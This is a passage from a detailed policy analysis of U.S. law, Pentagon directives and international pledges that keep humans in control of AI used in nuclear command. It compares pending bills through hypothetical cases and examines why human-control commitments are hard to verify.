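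Officials must approve the weapon again before it is fielded, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research in this second review. At this stage the officials want test results and trained operators. If engineers later make a substantial change to the weapon's algorithms, mission or targets, the process starts again.

Some weapons do not need these approvals. The largest group is "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attack and systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are also exempt. All of these weapons must still meet the human-judgment standard.

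Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the automation-bias experiments with Kahn, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive when the current version came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. He added that it does not cover early research, including laboratory work and field experiments.

The directive never mentions nuclear weapons, so in principle the three officials could approve an autonomous nuclear weapon under the same test as a conventional one, although the two-person rule and the president's sole authority would still be obstacles. The directive also applies only to weapons, so it does not cover software for missile warning, strike planning or message routing, even if a president relies heavily on it.

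An uncrewed vessel armed with a nuclear missile would fall under the directive. But if it could fire only at targets people had already chosen, it would probably count as semi-autonomous and need no senior approval, because the directive's categories depend on who selects the target. With a nuclear-armed vessel, the harder questions are who has custody of the weapon and how to confirm that an order is genuine. The directive covers those only through general requirements for cybersecurity and protection against tampering, scaled to the harm an intruder could do.

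### The update that has not appeared

Trump's memorandum gave the secretary of defence, whom it calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel a directive only once every ten years. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date six months after officials write it. That is a fair argument for yearly reviews, but they also give officials more chances to weaken a rule.

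The deadline for a new version was September 3, 2026. As of early December, the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without releasing it.

Under the White House memorandum, the update should ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but the memorandum does not specify whether to keep or drop the human-judgment standard. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering, and had received no answer when he spoke to NOTUS. Horowitz was less worried, because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably.

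The most important change for nuclear command would be a new definition of a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as itself a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive could begin to cover software that selects targets for conventional forces and also shapes what nuclear commanders believe. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours a more modest revision of the existing definitions.

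### Faster adoption under the same promise

The administration has acted ahead of the update. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone efforts together. A November 30 memo set near-term deadlines for the work and a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

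Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a shift from governance first to adoption first. The administration can pursue that shift without breaking its nuclear promise, which reserves certain steps for a person but does not limit the tools that person uses. In his 2025 testimony, Cotton said that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while humans kept authority over it.

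In effect, the government applies a different standard to nuclear decisions than to most other military AI. The June White House memorandum requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition describes a human on the loop, whereas the administration promises a human in the loop for nuclear decisions.

Both standards apply when conventional systems supply information for nuclear decisions. For example, a classifier might mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. Under the looser standard, an analyst need only watch the classifier's output and step in when something looks wrong. An officer who then reads the unchecked claim to the president is, at least literally, a human in the loop for "informing" the president. No public executive text explains whether this would satisfy the promise. An administration could therefore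 keep the promise while software produced most of what the president knew about a crisis.

### Who must obey, and who can check

The documents differ in whom they bind and how easily officials can change them.

| Text | Who must follow it | Who can waive or change it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | The executive branch, as policy | The administration, in new guidance | No outside body with power to enforce it |
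| AI framework, 2024 (apparently rescinded) | National security agencies | Deputies Committee could revise it; no waiver for banned uses | Agency AI and privacy officers, reporting partly in public |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | The whole Defense Department, including STRATCOM | Deputy secretary can waive senior approval in urgent military need; the department can rewrite the text | Senior officials and the Pentagon's testing office |
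| Report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | The executive branch, as policy | The administration | Other treaty members can object but cannot enforce it |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | National security agencies | The president | Mostly presidential advisers |

None of these documents binds the president, who could change the arrangement by ordering new policy. The nuclear commitment covers how others inform and carry out presidential decisions, so it protects the president's authority from machines and from subordinates who might delegate to them.

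Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need, but not the basic requirement for human judgment. A later deputy secretary could still change that requirement by approving a new directive, since a deputy secretary approved the 2023 version.

Outsiders have few ways to enforce these policies or check compliance. The White House framework and the memorandum that replaced it both state that they create no right anyone can enforce in court. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to say which weapons had gone through the directive's review, so the public could not tell how often reviewers had rejected one. Congress has since required reports of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026,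 Section 1061*. These reports would not reveal a weapon that the Pentagon had classed as semi-autonomous, because such a weapon needs no waiver.

The Pentagon's most independent technical check is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which judges whether weapons under its oversight have passed realistic tests. The department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Nguyen and Horowitz note that the June memorandum leaves accountability for AI with the military chain of command instead of external regulators (*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*).

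Companies that supply AI also have less freedom now to set their own limits on its use. The White House memorandum tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system the military depends on or materially change it without government approval. This makes sense in nuclear command, where a supplier that could switch off a communications tool would threaten positive control. But Hegseth went further on January 9 and ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, Liang reports. Under such a contract, a company that thought a nuclear use was unsafe could refuse it only if a law prohibited that use.

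## What Congress has enacted and proposed

Congress has enacted a policy on AI and nuclear weapons, but as of December 8, 2026, it had not enacted a ban. A Senate committee approved a ban in June as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congressional negotiators released a compromise version of the bill on December 8.

### The first bill

In April 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck, the only Republican of the four, proposed a bill on automated nuclear launches. According to a news story reposted by techyes, it would have barred the use of federal funds to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a nuclear launch, with an autonomous weapon that was "not subject to meaningful human control".

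A funding ban has some force even if nobody outside the government can sue over it, because federal officials can face penalties for spending money that Congress has forbidden them to spend. But the bill applied only to weapons, which don't include warning software, so a president could still have ordered a launch in response to a warning that no person had checked.

The bill did not become law.

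### Section 1638: a policy without a prohibition

Congress returned to the subject in Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which President Joe Biden signed in December 2024. The section declares it U.S. policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It mentions three things AI might affect: how weapons function, how forces validate messages from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". A positive action is something a person has to do, such as turning a key, so under this principle a launch should not go ahead merely because nobody stopped it.

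Section 1638 describes a result to avoid rather than forbidding specific uses of AI, so officials have to judge whether a given tool would cause that result. If STRATCOM wanted software to validate launch messages in place of two officers, it could argue that the software makes fewer mistakes and therefore strengthens the safeguard. A ban on automated validation would rule out the software regardless of its accuracy.

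The word "should" weakens the section further. Congress normally writes "shall" or "may not" to impose a duty, and courts generally treat "should" as guidance. The policy statement does not order any official to act and carries no penalty.

Suppliers whose contracts allow "any lawful use" of their AI could refuse a use that Congress had banned, but probably not one that only went against a policy statement.

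One advantage of Section 1638 over the executive texts is that a president cannot rescind a statute by memorandum. The section remained in force in June 2026, when Trump's memorandum apparently ended the ban in the Biden framework.

### The fiscal 2026 law

Trump signed the next NDAA on December 18, 2025, after votes of 312–112 in the House and 77–20 in the Senate, according to Holland & Knight (2025). The Institute for Law & AI counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in it. Many are meant to speed up adoption, while others require the Pentagon to develop standards for its use of AI.

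Two of the provisions the institute highlights could affect nuclear command indirectly. One creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to form policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence. The other requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Both could lead to better testing of any AI tool STRATCOM wanted to adopt, but neither prohibits any nuclear use of AI. The law also requires the Pentagon to report waivers of its directive on autonomous weapons, but that requirement doesn't prohibit nuclear uses either.

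### The prohibition the Senate committee approved

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting its fiscal 2027 NDAA on June 10, 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. The committee voted 18–9 to send the bill to the full Senate, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

Most of the committee's language on AI and autonomy came from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier. Both are Democrats, but the committee's Republican majority accepted the text. The committee also used substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly nevertheless voted against the NDAA, citing its $1.15 trillion price.

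The nuclear clause in the Coons–Reed bill covers only the decision to launch. The committee added "detonation", which also covers weapons that don't need to be launched, such as a warhead that an undersea vessel carries to its target.

Coons and Reed define autonomy broadly, as a capability that makes an action automatic or lets a system govern itself within set limits with minimal human oversight. The definition could include a simple timer, and it avoids arguments over whether a machine is intelligent enough to count as AI. That matters because an automatic launch system would not need machine learning.

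Under the Coons–Reed bill, only Congress could make exceptions to the nuclear ban, because they must be "provided in another statute". The secretary of defence could exempt a conventional weapon from continuous human monitoring after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, if no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. A memo about the bill, quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), describes human oversight as a requirement "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", but the nuclear ban would apply however reliable the software became.

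The ban's main weakness is that the Coons–Reed bill does not define "decision". If the word means the president's choice to use nuclear weapons, the ban does not cover the warnings and advice that come before that choice, or most of the steps that follow it.

Other parts of the Coons–Reed bill might cover some of those steps. The bill would require senior review of AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, and that review could extend to the warning and planning software that the Pentagon's directive leaves out. But the bill exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that missile warning software needs no review.

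The committee's version would also create a repository of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to Liang. The repository could be valuable for nuclear warning, where the available evidence consists mostly of false alarms.

The same NDAA would also speed up the department's adoption of AI. Section 1641 of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's full text, would require a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". Section 1642 would require security standards for them by December 15, 2027, including limits on what an agent may do and which data it may access. Shanahan expects such limits to be hard to enforce. An agent that gathered and summarised intelligence could influence a nuclear decision without making it, and the nuclear clause would not apply.

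### Gillibrand's wider ban

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* on June 2. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select targets for a nuclear weapon or for "the execution of launching or detonating" one. The Senate committee did not adopt the targeting ban.

The two proposals restrict AI at different steps. The committee's text limits AI's role in the decision to use a weapon. Gillibrand's ban covers the choice of targets, which usually comes before that decision, and the launch, which comes after. Her nuclear clause does not mention the decision, but another section of the bill addresses it less strictly, making it department policy that AI may support but not replace human judgment on the use of force.

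Gillibrand's bill also sets conditions on "high-consequence" AI. An official at the level of an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each application in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review. The department would have to document how the software can fail, keep records of its operation and prepare a fallback. It would also have to notify the armed services committees at least 15 days before first using a new category of high-consequence AI or, in extraordinary circumstances, within 48 hours afterwards.

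The department would have to name an accountable person or chain of people for each application. Those people would need training in the software's limits, the practical ability to stop it, and enough information to understand the basis for its important outputs. These conditions address automation bias much more directly than a rule requiring a human to be present. But the requirement to explain outputs applies only "to the extent technically feasible", which could exempt many machine-learning systems.

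The bill leaves some doubt about which nuclear software would have to meet these conditions. Its definition of high-consequence AI mentions any use relating to nuclear command, control and communications, but only among uses that the secretary designates. The categories that the secretary must designate include nuclear targeting and launch, for which the bill elsewhere bans AI outright, but not nuclear command as a whole. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) presents nuclear targeting as a use that requires a designated human decision-maker, but the ban would prevent the department from using AI for targeting even with one.

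### The compromise bill of December 8

The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated NDAA on December 8. They described it as a product of the bill their committee reported in June and the one the House passed on July 22. This suggests that the full Senate never passed its own version. If so, the nuclear prohibition had won a vote in committee but not on the Senate floor.

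The announcement does not mention AI, and it is not yet clear from public statements or press reports whether the prohibition survived. Negotiators may have kept it, narrowed it, replaced it with another policy statement or dropped it. Until the final wording is known, the June text is best treated as a committee's proposal.

The compromise had not passed when the leaders released it. The House version, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is time-stamped 5:30 that evening and had no bill number yet. Both chambers still had to approve the same text and send it to the president.

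### Five cases

The comparison below uses specific cases to show how four texts differ: the administration's human-in-the-loop promise of May 2026, Section 1638, the Senate committee's June text and Gillibrand's bill. The results are interpretations of the wording, and officials or judges could read some of it differently.

| Case | Executive promise | Section 1638 | Senate committee text | Gillibrand's bill |
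|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports an attack | Allowed if a person passes on the warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps only after testing and senior approval |
| AI ranks strike options | Allowed if a person presents the options | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if people chose the targets; banned if AI did |
| AI changes target coordinates | Probably breaks the promise | Against the policy, but not banned | Nuclear clause probably does not apply; a general rule on human judgment might | Banned if the target changes |
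| AI routes a launch order | Unclear | Allowed if crews can still validate the order | Allowed | Unclear |
| Uncrewed vessel acts on a stored order after losing contact | Probably breaks the promise | Against the policy, but not banned | Banned if the vessel judges whether to fire; otherwise unclear | Banned if AI carries out the launch; a simple timer might be allowed |

Suppose AI software combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are on their way. An officer relays the report without checking the data, and the president orders a launch. This would be lawful under the Senate text because the president made the decision. The executive promise might require more, but the officer arguably counts as the human in the loop for "informing" the president. None of the four texts clearly requires anyone to compare the original sensor readings. The Senate text would ban a system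 in which the alarm triggered a launch automatically.

AI that ranks strike options resembles the decision-support tools that General Cotton said STRATCOM was building. Gillibrand's bill would allow AI to make recommendations and set priorities, so software could rank plans whose targets people had already chosen. It could not put together a plan by choosing the targets itself.

Intermediate cases would be hard to settle. If a classifier labels a convoy as missile launchers and a planner adds the convoy to a target list, the planner has formally made the selection, but the software supplied the only reason for it. A strict reading would restrict much of the intelligence software that planners use, while a lenient one would allow AI to do most of the targeting as long as a person approved the list.

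After the president approves a strike on a mobile launcher, the launcher might move, and AI software might change the weapon's target coordinates to follow it without human approval. The Senate committee's nuclear clause probably would not apply, because the president has already decided to launch. One could argue, however, that striking a different place is a different decision, especially if the new location is near a city.

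The committee's text also bans lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This ban might cover a weapon that chose its own new target, depending on what level of judgment the Pentagon considered appropriate. Gillibrand's ban on AI target selection is clearer, although it would probably allow a small correction towards the same target.

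Suppose AI software chooses the route for a genuine launch order but does not change the order or decide whether to send it. Section 1638 is especially relevant to this case because it mentions the validation of messages. If the crew can still authenticate the order, the software has not obviously weakened that safeguard.

Gillibrand's bill could restrict AI software that chooses which communications link carries a launch order, depending on whether delivering the order is part of "the execution of launching" a weapon. A separate clause preserves the use of AI to defend military networks against cyberattack. That exception might cover software that avoids a hacked link but not software that only looks for the fastest one.

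An uncrewed vessel could act on a stored order in two scenarios. In one, it receives a valid order to fire at six o'clock, then loses contact at five. In the other, officials load an order before the patrol and tell the vessel to carry it out if it hears nothing for a set period and detects signs of a nuclear attack.

In the first version, a person has already chosen the time and target, so the Pentagon could argue that the vessel is only carrying out a human decision. In the second, the vessel determines whether the conditions are met, and that determination starts the launch. The Senate text would probably ban this second version, even if the vessel used simple rules rather than AI.

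Both versions conflict with the principle in Section 1638 that people should take positive action to carry out an order. They also fit badly with the executive branch's promise, which covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as decisions to begin it. If the president called off the strike at half past five, the cancellation would not reach the vessel. It might not reach a submarine crew that had lost contact either, but the crew members would still have to act together to fire, and they could notice signs that the order was out of date.

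Gillibrand's ban on using AI to execute a launch might not cover a simple timer. Her separate restrictions on autonomous weapons might not fill the gap, because a vessel that attacked only targets chosen by people could count as semi-autonomous. The Pentagon could then field it after a legal review, testing and a certification to Congress.

### Objections and replies

One objection to bills like these is that they would be redundant, because the Pentagon says it already complies with the limits they propose. When a March 2026 bill proposed banning AI-based nuclear launch decisions, along with other restrictions, The Independent quoted an earlier statement by Pentagon official Sean Parnell that the department did not want autonomous weapons operating without human involvement. The 2023 bill met a similar objection, because policy already required a human in the loop.

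Supporters reply that a policy is easier to change than a law. The apparent loss of the Biden framework's ban in June 2026 strengthens the case for a statute. When the 2023 bill came out, Buck said that AI could be useful to the military but that deploying nuclear weapons without a human chain of command would be reckless and should be prohibited. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), a statement from Coons's office, Reed says he wants to formalise international norms on where full human control is essential. He sees the 2026 bill as a first step towards U.S. leadership on military AI.

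The objection is strongest against the narrowest ban, which would only forbid letting a computer decide on a launch. If no official plans to allow that, the ban will change little in the near term. A ban on AI target selection would change more, because the military is already developing planning tools that might come close to selecting targets.

Each proposal depends on at least one term that is hard to define and open to dispute, such as "meaningful human control", "decision" or "selection of targets". The Coons–Reed bill tries to define "appropriate levels of human judgment" by dividing weapons into two levels according to how dangerous a failure would be. A failure would pose little or no risk to people at the first level and moderate to high risk at the second. But this definition does not specify what a person must do at either level.

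The Senate committee partly addressed this problem. According to Liang, its requirements include supervision, a way to intervene, a fail-safe that permits manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. Gillibrand's rules for an accountable decision-maker are also fairly concrete. An inspector could check whether an officer had been trained, or whether the officer could switch off a system, even without agreement on what counts as "meaningful" control.

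A rule that can apply to future technology has to be somewhat vague. Congress could reduce the vagueness by writing specific cases into the law. For example, it could require a person to approve any change to a nuclear weapon's target, and to use separate sensor data to confirm an attack before officials brief the president. Such rules would be easier to apply than a general ban, but they would make military procedures harder to change.

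If the president's power to order a nuclear strike comes from the Constitution, a president might object to Congress regulating how the order is prepared and carried out. The Coons–Reed and Gillibrand bills reduce this problem by restricting the secretary of defence or the department, not the president's choice to use nuclear weapons. Congress also has a strong claim to decide what equipment the armed forces may use, because the Constitution gives it the power to fund them and make rules for them. A conflict would be more likely if a president ordered the department to build a system that the law prohibited.

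The deterrence argument against a ban is that an enemy might be more tempted to attack if it expected to prevent retaliation by killing the president and other leaders. Automatic retaliation could remove that temptation, and Congress would give up that option by banning it. But an automatic system could also retaliate for an attack that never happened. The proposed bans would still let the United States try to deter such an attack by protecting its communications, its leaders and the submarines that could retaliate later.

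Coons argues that the military can keep its lead in AI "without running roughshod over safety concerns". His bill would make it Pentagon policy to use as much AI and autonomy as practicable, and the Senate committee kept that aim. His argument is convincing for the ban on launch decisions, which would leave almost all military AI untouched, but less so for Gillibrand's targeting ban. Software that found a safer aim point or noticed an error in a target list could reduce civilian deaths, and her bill might forbid the military to use it for nuclear plans.

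## Commitments with China and other nuclear states, and whether they can be checked

Congress can restrict only U.S. forces, but an automated launch system in Russia or China would endanger Americans at least as much as one at home. Since 2022, U.S. officials have tried to get other nuclear states to promise that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made some version of that promise, but no agreement includes a way to check it.

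### From the 2022 statement to Biden and Xi

In 2021 a commission Congress had set up to study AI and national security recommended that nuclear states affirm that only humans can authorise nuclear use. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, suggested a similar U.S. pledge in mid-2021. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he recalls that Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let AI make that decision.

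In an August 2022 working paper for that year's NPT review conference, the United States, Britain and France committed to "human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about using nuclear weapons. The U.S. posture review used almost the same wording two months later, so both documents are broad in scope and leave unclear which actions are critical.

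President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping issued a much narrower statement in November 2024. According to the White House text in ThePrint, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In a separate sentence, they called for developing military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". If AI software wrote the only report Xi read before ordering a strike, or chose new targets afterwards, China could still say a human had controlled the decision.

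Pranay Vaddi, Biden's senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, says in the same interview that he would not call the statement an agreement. He considers it a success in U.S.–China arms diplomacy when both governments include the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's commitment a valuable first step that leaves much work to do.

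The difference in wording would matter most once a nuclear war had begun. McGuire insists that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but he expects that AI might make later decisions, possibly including decisions to use more nuclear weapons. Letting AI make those later decisions would break the 2022 promise, which covers every critical action in carrying out a decision. It might also break the Biden–Xi statement, depending on whether "the decision" in that statement means only the first.

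China had an earlier chance to endorse the wider wording in September 2024, when officials at a summit on military AI in Seoul adopted a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" that repeated the 2022 language almost exactly. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that nearly 100 countries took part but China did not sign. The blueprint dealt with much besides nuclear weapons, so China may have had other reasons for not signing.

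### How the other nuclear states put it

The Arms Control Association has collected the statements of seven nuclear-armed states. Its list does not include Israel or North Korea.

| State | What it has said | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France (2022) | Humans will control and take part in all critical actions before and after a decision | Which actions are critical |
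| China (2024 and 2025) | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons and take "ultimate responsibility" for weapons | Whether a person must approve an action or only answer for it |
| Russia (2026) | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Which steps a machine may take alone |
| India (2026) | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | What counts as a decision |
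| Pakistan (in comments to the UN) | It supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and urges all nuclear states to endorse it | What counts as meaningful |

Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul blueprint, so on paper it has accepted a broader commitment than China or India.

In December 2024 comments on a UN resolution about military AI, Russia accepted human control as an important constraint but opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. The objection suits a government that wants few limits, but it is also fair, since U.S. legislators have had the same trouble with "meaningful human control" and "decision".

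Russia also inherited Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the best-known example of automated nuclear command. The Soviet system could reportedly send launch orders after an attack had destroyed the leadership in Moscow. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker makes the final choice. Perimeter arguably fits Russia's statement that human judgment is decisive if the crew can refuse to send the orders, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

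### The U.S.–China summits of 2026

President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May. On the flight home, Trump told reporters that they had discussed denuclearisation and that he had received "a very positive response". China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement that day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

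China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of Russia and the United States. It may find a human-control pledge easier to accept, because the pledge would not require limiting or counting warheads. Before the Beijing summit, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that the two presidents reaffirm the 2024 commitment and then discuss how to handle an emergency caused by an AI error.

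Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey wrote to Trump on September 15, the week before Xi was due in Washington. They asked him to get Xi to commit China to the principle in Section 1638, the policy statement they wrote for the fiscal 2025 defence law. "AI should never launch a nuclear weapon by itself," they wrote, according to IANS's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes* (2026). They told Trump that the United States "already requires" respect for the principle, but their provision uses the weaker word "should".

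Xi had agreed with Biden on much of this. A renewed promise would have shown that the commitment did not depend on who was U.S. president. A promise that matched Section 1638 would also have covered the people who carry out a launch order, whom the Biden–Xi statement does not clearly include.

At the Washington summit, the two governments instead set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages from both governments that establish the dialogue and the channel, and these passages do not mention nuclear weapons. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would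 have to report.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. Those communications may matter more for nuclear risk than the AI channel, since military officers would have to explain a false alarm.

The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's English text calls it AI throughout the passage on the dialogue. Xi's statement at the summit that AI development should always be "under human control" was about AI in general. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

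The next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, produced something closer to what Lieu and Markey wanted. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the following day that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies on Bessent's account and quotes no Chinese official.

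Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it includes conventional operations. It is also weaker, because a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it, for example by passing on a machine's recommendation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The written declaration that Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia released in Shenzhen doesn't mention AI (full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Trump and Xi also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include a sentence on human control that both governments publish, which would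 meet Vaddi's standard for success. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Why a human-control pledge is hard to verify

Arms inspectors have mostly checked objects. Under New START, they counted re-entry vehicles, and a government that wanted to cheat had to hide something large. A pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons concerns how a government would decide whether to use them. No such decision is made in peacetime, so inspectors have nothing to observe, and evidence from a nuclear war would come too late.

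The equipment that would carry out the decision is not much easier to inspect. Suppose a country has a program that drafts a launch order, and a single setting determines whether it waits for an officer's approval. Inspectors could confirm that approval is required, and a technician could change the setting that afternoon. By contrast, a new missile silo takes months to build, and satellites can photograph the work.

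A country could also keep two versions of the software. Inspectors would examine the one that requires human approval, while the other ran on a computer they did not know about. Searching every military computer in a country is not practical, and no nuclear state would allow it.

Cryptography could solve a small part of the problem. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If inspectors recorded the hash of the approved software, they could later confirm that a particular computer still held the same file. But they would have to trust the device that calculated the hash, and they would still not know whether another computer could send the order.

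Even with the complete, unchanged file for a machine-learning system, inspectors might be unable to predict how it would behave in a crisis unlike any they had tested. Its behaviour also depends on the data it receives, which may come from sensors and networks that the inspection doesn't cover.

Outside observers cannot tell whether a person chose an order or software generated it, because both could use the same transmitters, format and codes. They also cannot tell whether an officer checks a warning carefully or approves whatever appears on the screen. An officer who approves everything still satisfies most of the written pledges, even though automation bias has removed most of the value of having a person there.

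A state that is keeping its commitment would still have good reason to refuse an inspection. To prove that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons, it would have to show who that person is, how warnings reach them and how they send orders. An enemy could use that information to kill the decision-maker, jam the link or forge a message. Inspections could therefore weaken positive control. Vaddi describes the way each country is integrating AI into its military as "a well-kept secret".

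Spying can provide some of the missing evidence. A defector or an intercepted document might reveal an automatic launch system that no satellite could find. But hacking into another country's nuclear command system to see what its software does would be dangerous, because the victim could not tell whether the intruder wanted to read the software or disable it.

States may also have reasons to exaggerate how automated their nuclear command systems are. A government that fears an attack on its leaders might want its enemies to believe that retaliation is automatic, even if a person would make the decision. Its actual practice could then be safer than other states believe, and it would have little reason to correct them.

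### What governments could exchange

These obstacles rule out anything like New START's missile inspections but allow more modest exchanges. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Several measures could begin to do that, although none would prove that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons in a war.

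Definitions would be the easiest subject to discuss, and discussing them would reveal no secrets. The governments could answer a list of concrete questions rather than use abstract terms, which Russia rejects. For example, may software change a nuclear weapon's target after the leader has approved a strike? May a launch be based on a warning that nobody has checked against a second sensor? The answers would show where the governments disagree about what they have promised, but not whether they keep their promises.

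A published doctrine could specify which steps require a person and what happens if the national leader is dead or out of contact. Other governments could compare it with leaks, military manuals and the behaviour of forces in exercises, and an open contradiction would embarrass the state that published it. But a doctrine only describes what officers are supposed to do. States also tend to keep their succession plans vague, because an enemy could use a precise plan to choose targets.

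Engineers could exchange accounts of how they test AI for nuclear use, including whether they test planning tools under a deadline and whether they sometimes feed officers wrong recommendations to see how many the officers catch. This would help careless states learn from careful ones, but it would not show that the software in service is the version that passed the tests. Sharing detailed results could also be dangerous, because an attacker who knew a warning system's exact alarm threshold could work out what might go undetected.

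Incident notices have a precedent in a 1971 agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately if their missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A U.S.–China version could also cover false alarms caused by AI errors. If a Chinese classifier mistook a space launch for an attack and Chinese forces began to disperse, China could send a prompt message explaining movements that U.S. satellites would detect anyway.

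The absence of notices would prove little, however, because a government might conceal a failure out of embarrassment or not know that AI had caused it. A government could also send a false notice to hide real preparations, so the receiving side would still have to watch what the other side's forces did. The two governments could use the channel agreed in September to send these notices if they decide that nuclear warning errors count as AI incidents.

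Chatham House suggests adding AI-caused emergencies to the two countries' crisis protocols and exercises. If each side observed the other's exercises, it could see whether officers question a doubtful warning, how they reach a superior and whether they can switch off a faulty tool. But the hosts would pick their best officers and leave out their most sensitive systems. A joint exercise using an invented country's command system would expose less and might teach just as much about communication, but it would provide no evidence about either side's real equipment.

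Two-person procedures come closest to something an inspector could see. A host could demonstrate that a missile launch needs two officers to turn keys too far apart for one person to reach, and that no computer is wired to turn them. This would be good evidence about the last step at that site, but it would not show where the order came from, because two conscientious officers would also turn their keys for a valid-looking order produced by software. To show where orders come from, the host would have to let inspectors into the command posts that issue them, which it is least likely to do.

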